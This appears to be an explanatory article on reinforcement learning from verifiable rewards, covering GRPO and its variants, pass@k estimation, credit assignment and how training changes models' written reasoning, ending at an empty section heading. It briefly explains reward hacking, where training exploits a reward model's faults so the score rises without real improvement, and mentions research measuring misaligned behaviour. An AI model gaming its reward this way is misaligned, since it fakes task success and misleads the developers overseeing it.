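# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards: how it shapes the reasoning of AI models, and the errors that remain on moderately complex tasks

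## Verifiable rewards, reasoning models and moderately complex tasks

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at a problem. A program checks each attempt, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It is central to building reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. The method spread through the industry from late 2024, and by the end of 2026 reasoning models had helped to settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. They still make mistakes on tasks that a careful, patient person could finish.

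### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text before running the model again. Because sampling involves chance, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Runs are much alike at a low temperature and vary more as it rises.

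The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers adjust them so that the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text. Most models are then tuned further on example answers. Here, "base model" means the model before RLVR, with or without earlier tuning, although many researchers use the term only for a model that has only been pretrained.

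The text that a reasoning model produces before its answer is called its written reasoning, or chain of thought. The model samples these tokens like any others. They can help because every later token depends on them. For example, once the model has written a subtotal, it can use it in the next step.

### Two problems and their checks

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, gives the example of adding up all prime numbers below 20. A good response lists the eight primes, adds them one at a time (5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58, 77) and puts the final 77 in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting that makes the answer easy for a program to find. The program gives a reward of 1 if the boxed number matches the stored answer, 77, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't check the running totals, so a response that left out the 2 and then mistakenly added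 2 too many elsewhere would also earn 1.

His coding example is a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The sequence starts with 0 and 1, and each later number is the sum of the previous two. Many different programs do this correctly, so a submission can't be checked by comparing it with a single text. Instead, unit tests run the function on inputs whose correct outputs are known. For example, 0 must give 0, 1 must give 1, and 10 must give 55. The function usually has to pass every test to earn a reward of 1, though some developers give partial credit.

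The verifier is the program that accepts or rejects an attempt. It can compare answers, run unit tests or, for formal mathematics, check proofs. According to Lambert, his team first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" fits better because some tasks, like the Fibonacci one, can be checked even though they have no single true answer.

Reinforcement learning is much older than language models. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general setting, in which a system in some state takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and changes its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probabilities the model computes. RLVR samples several answers to each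 of many questions, adjusts the model's parameters to make the answers that passed more likely, and repeats the process, often with the same questions. It doesn't require anyone to supply worked solutions. An algorithm such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) sets the size of each adjustment by comparing attempts at the same problem.

### Checks in place of ratings

Before RLVR, developers used reinforcement learning mainly to make chatbots helpful and polite, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer. The model's score serves as the reward. This method suits requests such as explaining opportunity cost, where one explanation can be clearer or more complete than another but no program can determine which is better. However, an expert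 told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the signal is subjective. Mathematics and coding problems, by contrast, have answers that a program can verify.

A reward model is also only an approximation of what people want, and training can exploit its faults, so that the score rises while what it is meant to measure does not. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave it as a reason for not using neural reward models when training on reasoning problems. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's. The verifier alone gave better results on grade-school word problems, and combining the two seemed to add noise.

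Most developers use both methods in the same model. For the finished R1, DeepSeek used rule-based checks on mathematics, code and logic, and trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model had ranked. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

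### A short history

The idea behind reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is older than the term. Lambert points to the "self-taught reasoner" work and a method called TRICE, which used the correctness of the final answer to improve a model's reasoning in 2022 and 2023. These methods did not scale as later ones did, and he notes that, according to several sources, the first starting models strong enough for such training appeared around 2024.

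OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described o1 as a model trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought, but did not give the training recipe. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, and o1 solved 74.4%. The accuracy of o1 rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer.

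The name came two months later, in the Tülu 3 report from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert and colleagues kept the usual objective of preference training but replaced the reward model with a verification function. They trained on about 30,000 prompts, which included grade-school and competition mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program could check. The gains were modest. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on the grade-school problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the competition problems. The 70-billion-parameter model did not improve on the grade-school problems, where it already scored 93.5%.

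DeepSeek's report of January 2025 applied the same idea to a model fresh from pretraining, skipping the usual round of worked examples, to produce R1-Zero. The model was rewarded for a correct final result and for putting its reasoning between designated markers. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the full run of 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Nature* published a version of the report that September. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the model "quite influential", which seems an understatement given that Lambert's table of notable reasoning-model reports from 2025 has 26 entries, including R1.

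### One attempt or many

All of these scores depend on how many attempts the model gets. The chance that a single attempt is correct is pass@1, and the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, worked out the usual way of estimating it. They sampled n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the c attempts that passed the unit tests, and computed

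$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over all problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 10 attempts of which 2 are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three miss both, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. A more obvious route is to estimate pass@1 first and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but on average this gives a value that is too low.

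The two measures can differ widely. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. One problem was to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, which takes a single line of Python. Codex passed in 17% of attempts. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 84% of the time. On a harder problem, which involved undoing a simple scrambling of letters, it passed in 0.5% of attempts, so at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 39% of the time.

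A high pass@k is useful only if the user can tell which attempt is correct. Unit tests make this easy. Without them, the user has to use a weaker method, such as choosing the most common answer. On the AIME, choosing the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score from 74% to 83%.

### What counts as moderately complex

A moderately complex task here means one with rules that are easy to state and a solution that needs roughly ten to a few hundred dependent steps, or a small search. Each dependent step builds on earlier ones, so a mistake in the middle usually makes the final answer wrong. The sum of primes above takes seven additions, slightly too few to qualify.

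The Tower of Hanoi provides a convenient scale of task complexity. The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on another peg by moving the top disk from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the n − 1 disks above it must move to the spare peg, and afterwards they must move back on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, and since one disk needs one move, T(n) = 2^n − 1. Four disks need 15 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. Adding disks increases the number of moves but doesn't change the rules or the method. On this scale, moderately complex means about four to eight disks.

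Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for "moderate", and a fixed one would soon be out of date because what is hard depends on the model. A current model would have no difficulty with the one-line function that Codex got wrong in five attempts out of six. By September 2024, OpenAI was describing two standard sets of school and competition mathematics problems as too easy to tell the best models apart. The number of steps is also a crude measure of difficulty, since two hundred moves that follow a fixed pattern may be easier than a search through twenty possibilities with no pattern.

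A residual error is one that a model still makes, after RLVR, on a kind of task that it usually solves or has the knowledge to solve. For example, a model that solves the seven-disk puzzle in nine runs out of ten makes a residual error if, in the tenth, it puts a disk on a smaller one at move 90. Failing to prove a theorem that nobody knows how to prove doesn't count as a residual error. Residual errors often show up as a pass@k close to 100% with a pass@1 well below it, but this is only a rough guide, since a model can also misread the same question in the same way on every attempt.

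### The puzzle in 2026

These errors are strange because AI has also solved very hard problems in mathematics. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports the results that followed. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and reported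 the next day that all the steps were valid.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. According to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), AI systems had solved every problem in the set at least once by 12 September, and Epoch AI called the tier saturated.

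In the same announcement, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI recommends the model's computer use for chores such as filling in online forms and updating customer records. Few people would consider that kind of work harder than research mathematics, yet the model falls more than a quarter short of the maximum score. The score is only weak evidence about reasoning, since a model can also fail such a task by misreading the screen.

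Some of the contrast comes from how people count successes. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that companies announce successes but not failures, often without disclosing the number of attempts, the cost or the amount of human guidance. They gave five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. A model has to get a proof right only once, because a checker will pick out the correct proof from any number of failures. This is much closer to pass@k than to pass@1. Someone who gives a model a stack of forms gets one attempt and usually has no checker. But selective announcements cannot explain a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, because it is a fixed set of problems.

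Opinions about the rest differ widely. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts a study by Apple researchers, which reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on surprisingly simple puzzles, with the gold medals that such models won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Williams suggests that the ability to prove great theorems may not carry far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and code, so a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would fit a training method that works best where answers are easy to check. But a program can instantly check a Tower of Hanoi solution, and much other moderately complex work, so a shortage of checks cannot fully explain the models' failures.

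## How one checked answer changes the model

Under GRPO, a model learns only from questions that it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. This matters for the errors that remain after training, because they occur mostly on tasks that the model usually solves.

GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. Its main predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how much reward an answer will earn, and compares the actual reward with that estimate. GRPO instead compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question, so it doesn't need the second network and training takes fewer resources. The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* came from a learned reward model, whereas in RLVR they come from a verifier. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as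 the predominant way of doing RLVR.

### One training step

A step starts with a question $q$. The model samples a group of $G$ attempts, $o_1$ to $o_G$, and the verifier gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's mean reward $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

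If $k$ of the $G$ attempts are correct, then $\mu = k/G$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The standard deviation measures how much the results vary across attempts. It is 0 when all the attempts pass or all fail, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half pass.

Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of each token. It then adjusts the parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely. A real training step does this for many questions at once.

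Sampling is slow, so developers often make several adjustments from one batch of attempts. After the first adjustment, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the attempts, and further changes in the same direction could go too far. GRPO therefore keeps track of how much the probability of each token has changed since sampling:

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\, o_{i,<t})}$$

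The numerator is the probability that the current model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to token $t$ of attempt $i$, given the question and the tokens before it. The denominator is the same probability under the model that did the sampling. Training tries to raise the following quantity, averaged over questions:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\frac{\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}}{G\,L_i}$$

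Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 0.30 when the model sampled it. Raising that probability increases $J$ only up to 0.36. If the attempt was wrong, lowering the probability increases $J$ only down to 0.24. DeepSeekMath made only one adjustment per batch, so every ratio was 1 and the clipping had no effect.

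The last term penalises drift from a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from. For each token,

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

which is 0 if the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If training doubles a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, $D$ is about 0.19. DeepSeekMath set $\beta$ to 0.04, so the penalty for that token would be less than 0.01. The term is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out.

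### Eight attempts at one question

For a group of eight, the formulas give these values:

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

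With two correct attempts out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. The rarer outcome gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. With seven correct attempts, the single wrong one gets −2.65, while each correct one gets +0.38.

If none or all eight of the attempts are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The question then doesn't change the model, except through any drift penalty.

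An advantage of −2.65 looks severe, but it applies to one attempt in eight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the combined effect of a whole group. Let $s_i$ be the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make attempt $i$ more likely, and let $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ be the averages of these directions over the correct and the wrong attempts. Leaving aside clipping, the drift penalty and the division by length, the update from one question is

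$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

The model moves towards what its correct attempts share and away from what its wrong attempts share, and the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A group with one wrong attempt therefore gives an update about two thirds as large as an evenly split group (0.33 against 0.50), if correct and wrong attempts differ by the same amount in both groups.

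### Tasks the model has almost mastered

Suppose a model solves a type of task in 99% of its attempts. All eight attempts in a group will be correct with probability 0.99^8, or about 92%, so only about one group in thirteen produces any signal. More generally, a group gives no signal with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds and $G$ is the number of attempts in the group.

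At this accuracy, almost every wrong attempt is grouped with seven correct ones and gets the full −2.65. But errors are rare, so most of the computing goes to groups that don't change the model. Averaged over all groups of eight, a question that the model solves half the time produces an update about 18 times as large as a question it solves 99% of the time, again assuming that right and wrong attempts differ equally in both.

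These figures are calculated, not measured on a particular model, and they assume that the attempts are independent. The waste in practice depends on how difficult the problems are. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, including groups in which every attempt fails. Drawing groups from the recorded attempts instead of using the formula gave nearly the same figure.

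One remedy is dynamic sampling, part of a variant of GRPO called DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization). It samples more groups than it needs and discards those in which all attempts got the same reward, so that every group in the batch contributes. This keeps the updates from shrinking as the model improves, but it requires more sampling as errors become rarer. At 99% accuracy, the software has to sample about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to find one group with an error.

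Larger groups have a similar limit. In a group of 64, the chance that every attempt succeeds falls to 53%, but 64 attempts contain 0.64 errors on average, whether they form one group of 64 or eight groups of 8. Bay and Yearick calculated how large a group has to be for its average update to reach 95% of what an unlimited group would give. The answer is 11 attempts for a question that the model solves half the time, and 69 for one that it solves 95% or 5% of the time. A single group size for all questions, commonly 8 or 16, therefore gives too few attempts to the nearly solved ones.

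Harder problems change the model more, because they make failure common again. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week training run that generated more than 100 million attempts, for a model whose parameters are free to download. The company started with several million checkable tasks and kept nearly one million. It removed tasks on which all or most attempts in a group failed, or all or most succeeded. It added a harder set of software engineering tasks 83% of the way through the run. The model's pass@1 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 35% shortly before this to 41% at the end. Since there was no comparison run without the harder tasks, it's unclear how much of the gain came from them.

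A filter like this removes the tasks on which residual errors occur, and with good reason, since these tasks provide little training signal for the computing they use. But an error that causes one failure in a hundred attempts at an easy task then gets corrected only if the model also makes it on harder tasks, or if training on something else happens to make it less frequent.

If its mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a task of 100 dependent steps in only 37% of attempts. Nearly every group of eight attempts then contains both successes and failures, which gives training a signal to learn from. A slip that is too rare to provide much signal in short tasks can therefore be a frequent cause of failure in long ones. Some evidence also suggests that training carries over between subjects. Reflection AI used no web-search tasks in the first 83%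 of this training, yet its model's score on a browsing test rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks. Because that score was far from perfect throughout, it provides little evidence about whether the last 1% of errors also shrinks.

Making problems harder eventually leads to the opposite trouble, groups in which every attempt fails. Shi and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving a copy of the model the correct answer and having it write reasoning that leads there. They kept the reasoning that ended correctly and showed it to the copy. They then trained the original model, which saw only the question, to match the copy's token probabilities. This gives a separate signal for each token and doesn't require the original model to succeed first. After ten hours of training on chemistry questions, an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 41.5% to 82.9% with this method and to 73.9% with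 GRPO. On biology questions, the two methods differed by less than one point.

### Corrections to GRPO and current practice

GRPO divides by the length of the attempt and by the standard deviation, and both divisions have side effects. A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") removes the divisions.

The division by length spreads an attempt's advantage over its tokens. In a group with two correct attempts, a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens gets −0.00058 per token, and one of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong attempt less than each token of a short one, and wrong answers can grow longer without improving. Among correct attempts, it reinforces the tokens of short ones more strongly. According to *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to clipping, the correction in Dr. GRPO makes models use tokens more efficiently.

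Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the attempts mostly agree. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math it raises the share of the training signal that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Dr. GRPO removes this bias by omitting the division. The lone wrong attempt among eight then gets −0.875 instead of −2.65, and the group's update is 44% as large as that of an evenly split group instead of 66%. Lambert points out a drawback on difficult questions, where a few correct attempts among many failures may be especially valuable. Omitting the division also weakens the signal from a few failures among many successes, so the bias helped slightly with residual errors.

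In Bay and Yearick's controlled test, GRPO raised success on the hardest questions while Dr. GRPO stalled. The test used 6,000 simulated questions, each with its own adjustable chance of success, instead of a language model. It confirms that the formulas describe the training process correctly, but it doesn't show that the difference between the two methods is large in real training.

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, clips whole attempts instead of individual tokens. GRPO computes a separate probability ratio for each token, and these ratios can be erratic over thousands of tokens. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole attempt, adjusted for its length. This is meant to make training more stable, particularly in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. In these models, a small parameter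 change can switch which subnetworks handle a token and sharply alter its probability.

Reflection AI's report describes such a system from late 2026. The company calls its algorithm "GRPO-style", and most of its changes deal with timing and consistency. Half of the attempts took less than about 12 minutes, but in one training step out of five, at least one attempt took more than six hours. Waiting for the slowest would have left much of the hardware idle, so the company kept updating the model while attempts were still in progress. On average, a token came from a version of the model five updates old. To keep the probabilities comparable, the software recorded which subnetworks had handled each token and reused them during training. A small penalty on length favoured the shorter of two equally good answers. Developers of the strongest closed models publish much less about their algorithms,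 so it is hard to say how similar theirs are.

### Credit for individual steps

Even with these corrections, all tokens in an attempt share one advantage. For example, one response to the primes problem reaches 77 through two mistakes that cancel out. If it were one of two correct attempts in a group of eight, both mistakes would get an advantage of +1.73, the same as the valid steps. In a failed attempt in that group, nine good steps and the single bad step after them would all get −0.58. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve the reward. A process reward addresses it directly by also scoring the intermediate steps. It did better in DeepSeekMath's comparison, but it requires some way to judge those steps.

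With outcome rewards alone, credit assignment depends on averages. Suppose a habit, such as rewriting the question before starting, appears in one of the two correct attempts and three of the six wrong ones. It gets +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, for a total of 0, so on balance this group neither strengthens nor weakens it. If it appears in both correct attempts and three wrong ones, the total is +1.73 and the group strengthens it. A mistake that usually leads to a wrong answer will be more common in failed attempts, so training should suppress it over many groups, but mistakes that rarely change the answer have almost no effect on the rewards.

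### When a final check can teach a chain of steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, turned this reasoning into a theory. In their simplified model, a language model already has a fixed set of skills and has to learn which one to use at each step of a chain. The verifier sees only the final result. For each skill at each step they define the task-advantage ratio, which compares the chance of passing with that choice to the chance of passing without it:

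$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{skill chosen at this step})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{another skill chosen})}$$

Training on accepted attempts changes the model's score for that skill, on average, by an amount proportional to

$$P(\text{skill chosen}\mid\text{pass})\,\big(1-P(\text{skill chosen})\big)\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho}\right)$$

The last factor sets the direction. If a choice raises the chance of passing from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5 and the factor is +0.33. If it raises the chance from 59% to 60%, the factor is +0.017, and learning is about twenty times slower. The middle factor makes the signal vanish at the level of single steps. Once the model makes the right choice 99% of the time, that factor is 0.01, however important the choice is.

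In the learnable case, every wrong step reduces the chance of passing. For example, if each wrong step halves it, a chain with three wrong steps passes one time in eight. Every correct choice has a clear advantage, which doesn't shrink as the chain gets longer. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to find the correct chain grows roughly with the square of its length, so a chain of 40 steps needs about four times as many updates as one of 20.

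Their contrasting case is parity. The input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the bits at certain secret positions. The model goes through the string and includes or skips each bit. Suppose the secret positions are the first and third. A chain that multiplies the first and second bits gives the correct answer whenever the second and third are equal, which happens in half of all strings. Any wrong selection passes half the time, whether it has one position wrong or all of them, so fixing one mistake doesn't raise the pass rate unless it is the only one left. If the base model chooses at random, the advantage of a correct choice (the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1) is 1/2^(d−1) for a string of d bits. This is 1 in 512 for 10 bits and about 1 in 500,000 for 20 bits.

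Barzilai and colleagues think that ordinary reasoning problems are rarely like parity, since a wrong step usually makes a correct answer less likely. That seems right for most moderately complex tasks. In the Tower of Hanoi, an illegal move makes the whole solution fail if the verifier checks every move, so correct moves have a large advantage. However, the theory counts only updates from accepted attempts, not how many attempts it takes to find them. If the model has a one-half chance of choosing correctly at each of 20 steps, and any error is fatal, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, so almost every group would contain only failures.

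The theory also shows how training can settle on a wrong method. In one example, the question is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model has to write two digits. Two 1s always pass, two 2s pass only if the question was 1, and mixed answers always fail. The model can't adapt its choice to the question. Let $p$ be the probability that it writes 1 at each step. If the first digit is 1, the attempt passes with probability $p$. If the first digit is 2, it passes with probability $(1-p)/2$. The first probability is larger only if $p$ is above one third.

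A model that starts at 0.3 therefore learns to write 2 every time. Its success rate rises from about 34% to 50% and stays there, but it stops using the method that always works. A developer watching the average reward would see steady improvement for most of the run. With very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would lower the threshold to one quarter, but models starting below that would still learn the wrong method. The example is artificial, but it shows that training with the same verifier can lead a better base model to the right method and a weaker one to the wrong method.

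### Measuring which traits spread

Barzilai and colleagues leave open whether anyone can measure these advantages in real language models. Related work from late 2026 starts from a trait, meaning any property of an output that a researcher can score, and asks why it becomes more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If $s$ is the trait score of an output and $f$ is the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before, the average trait level changes by

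$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(f, s) + \mathbb{E}[f\,\Delta s]$$

The first term measures selection and is positive if outputs with more of the trait become more likely. The second measures changes in the score of the same output. It is zero for a trait that can be scored from the text alone, such as a certain phrase or a recurring mistake, but may not be zero for a trait defined by the model's internal activity, because training can change how the model represents the trait.

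Under the selection term, even a useless habit spreads if it happens to be more common in the attempts that pass, as in the groups of eight above, much as a neutral gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a framework for this kind of measurement called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several models and training set-ups. The paper focuses mainly on misaligned behaviour, where developers could change the training itself if they knew which pressure was responsible.

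## What training changes in the written reasoning

After RLVR, a model usually writes longer answers, checks its work more often and begins its answers in much the same way each time. These changes come from a small share of the tokens in an answer. At most points, the trained model and the base model give nearly the same probabilities to the possible next tokens.

### Longer answers and more checking

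In the best-known example, R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although its rewards did not depend on length. *DeepSeek-R1* also tracks ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check". By the end of training, R1-Zero used them five to seven times as often as at the start. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait", wrote of an "aha moment" and went back to the first step.

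The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. Some of the late change may come from a higher token limit, though. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and the length of attempts jumped. Longer training helped most on hard problems. On the easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy soon reached 90% to 95%, while on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

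Other models show the same pattern. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied this kind of training to many base models. Over 80 rounds of training, the average answer of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200, and its accuracy more than tripled. In some unstable runs, though, models repeated themselves until they hit the length limit.

Some of the growth may come from GRPO's division by length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with both algorithms. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. Length is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned to reason.

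### What base models already did

DeepSeek described the "aha moment" as emerging during training. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting model. The base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and proposed to verify its work. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it inserted "awkward silence", wrote that it was overthinking, and tried again. R1-Zero reflected more often, but answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. One possible reason is that a model checks its work more on questions it finds hard.

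The base model's habits also affect how much it gains from training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examines four of them: verifying a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. The experiments used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Verification and backtracking mattered most there, though different habits may matter more in other tasks. The paper concludes that starting with such habits is a cause of later improvement. This fits how GRPO works, since it can only strengthen a habit that already appears in some of the model's attempts.

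### Most tokens stay the same

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured how far RLVR moves a model's individual choices. The team took answers from trained models and, at every position, compared the probabilities that the trained model and its base model gave to the next token after the same text. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

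$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the possible tokens. It is 0 if the models agree exactly and about 0.69 if they have no possible token in common. Suppose one model gives "So" a probability of 80% and "Wait" 20%, and the other model gives the reverse. The divergence is then about 0.19. The team treated values above 0.1 as high.

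In a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, the divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of token positions. In a version trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe, it was near zero at more than 98%. The DAPO version had no drift penalty, so a penalty can't explain why its changes were sparse. Much of a mathematical solution is so predictable that any two competent models would continue it the same way, so some agreement is unsurprising. But supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed far more positions in the same base model.

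Training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. Even at positions where the two models' predictions diverged sharply, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

The team then swapped tokens between the two models at these positions. Inserting about 38 tokens from the SimpleRL model into each of the base model's answers, just under 4% of the text, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. In the other direction, about 29 tokens from the base model were enough to bring the trained model back down to 8%. The DAPO model was stronger, and matching its 44% took about 280 tokens per answer. Most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable to a human reader but led to wrong answers.

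### Why answers start to begin alike

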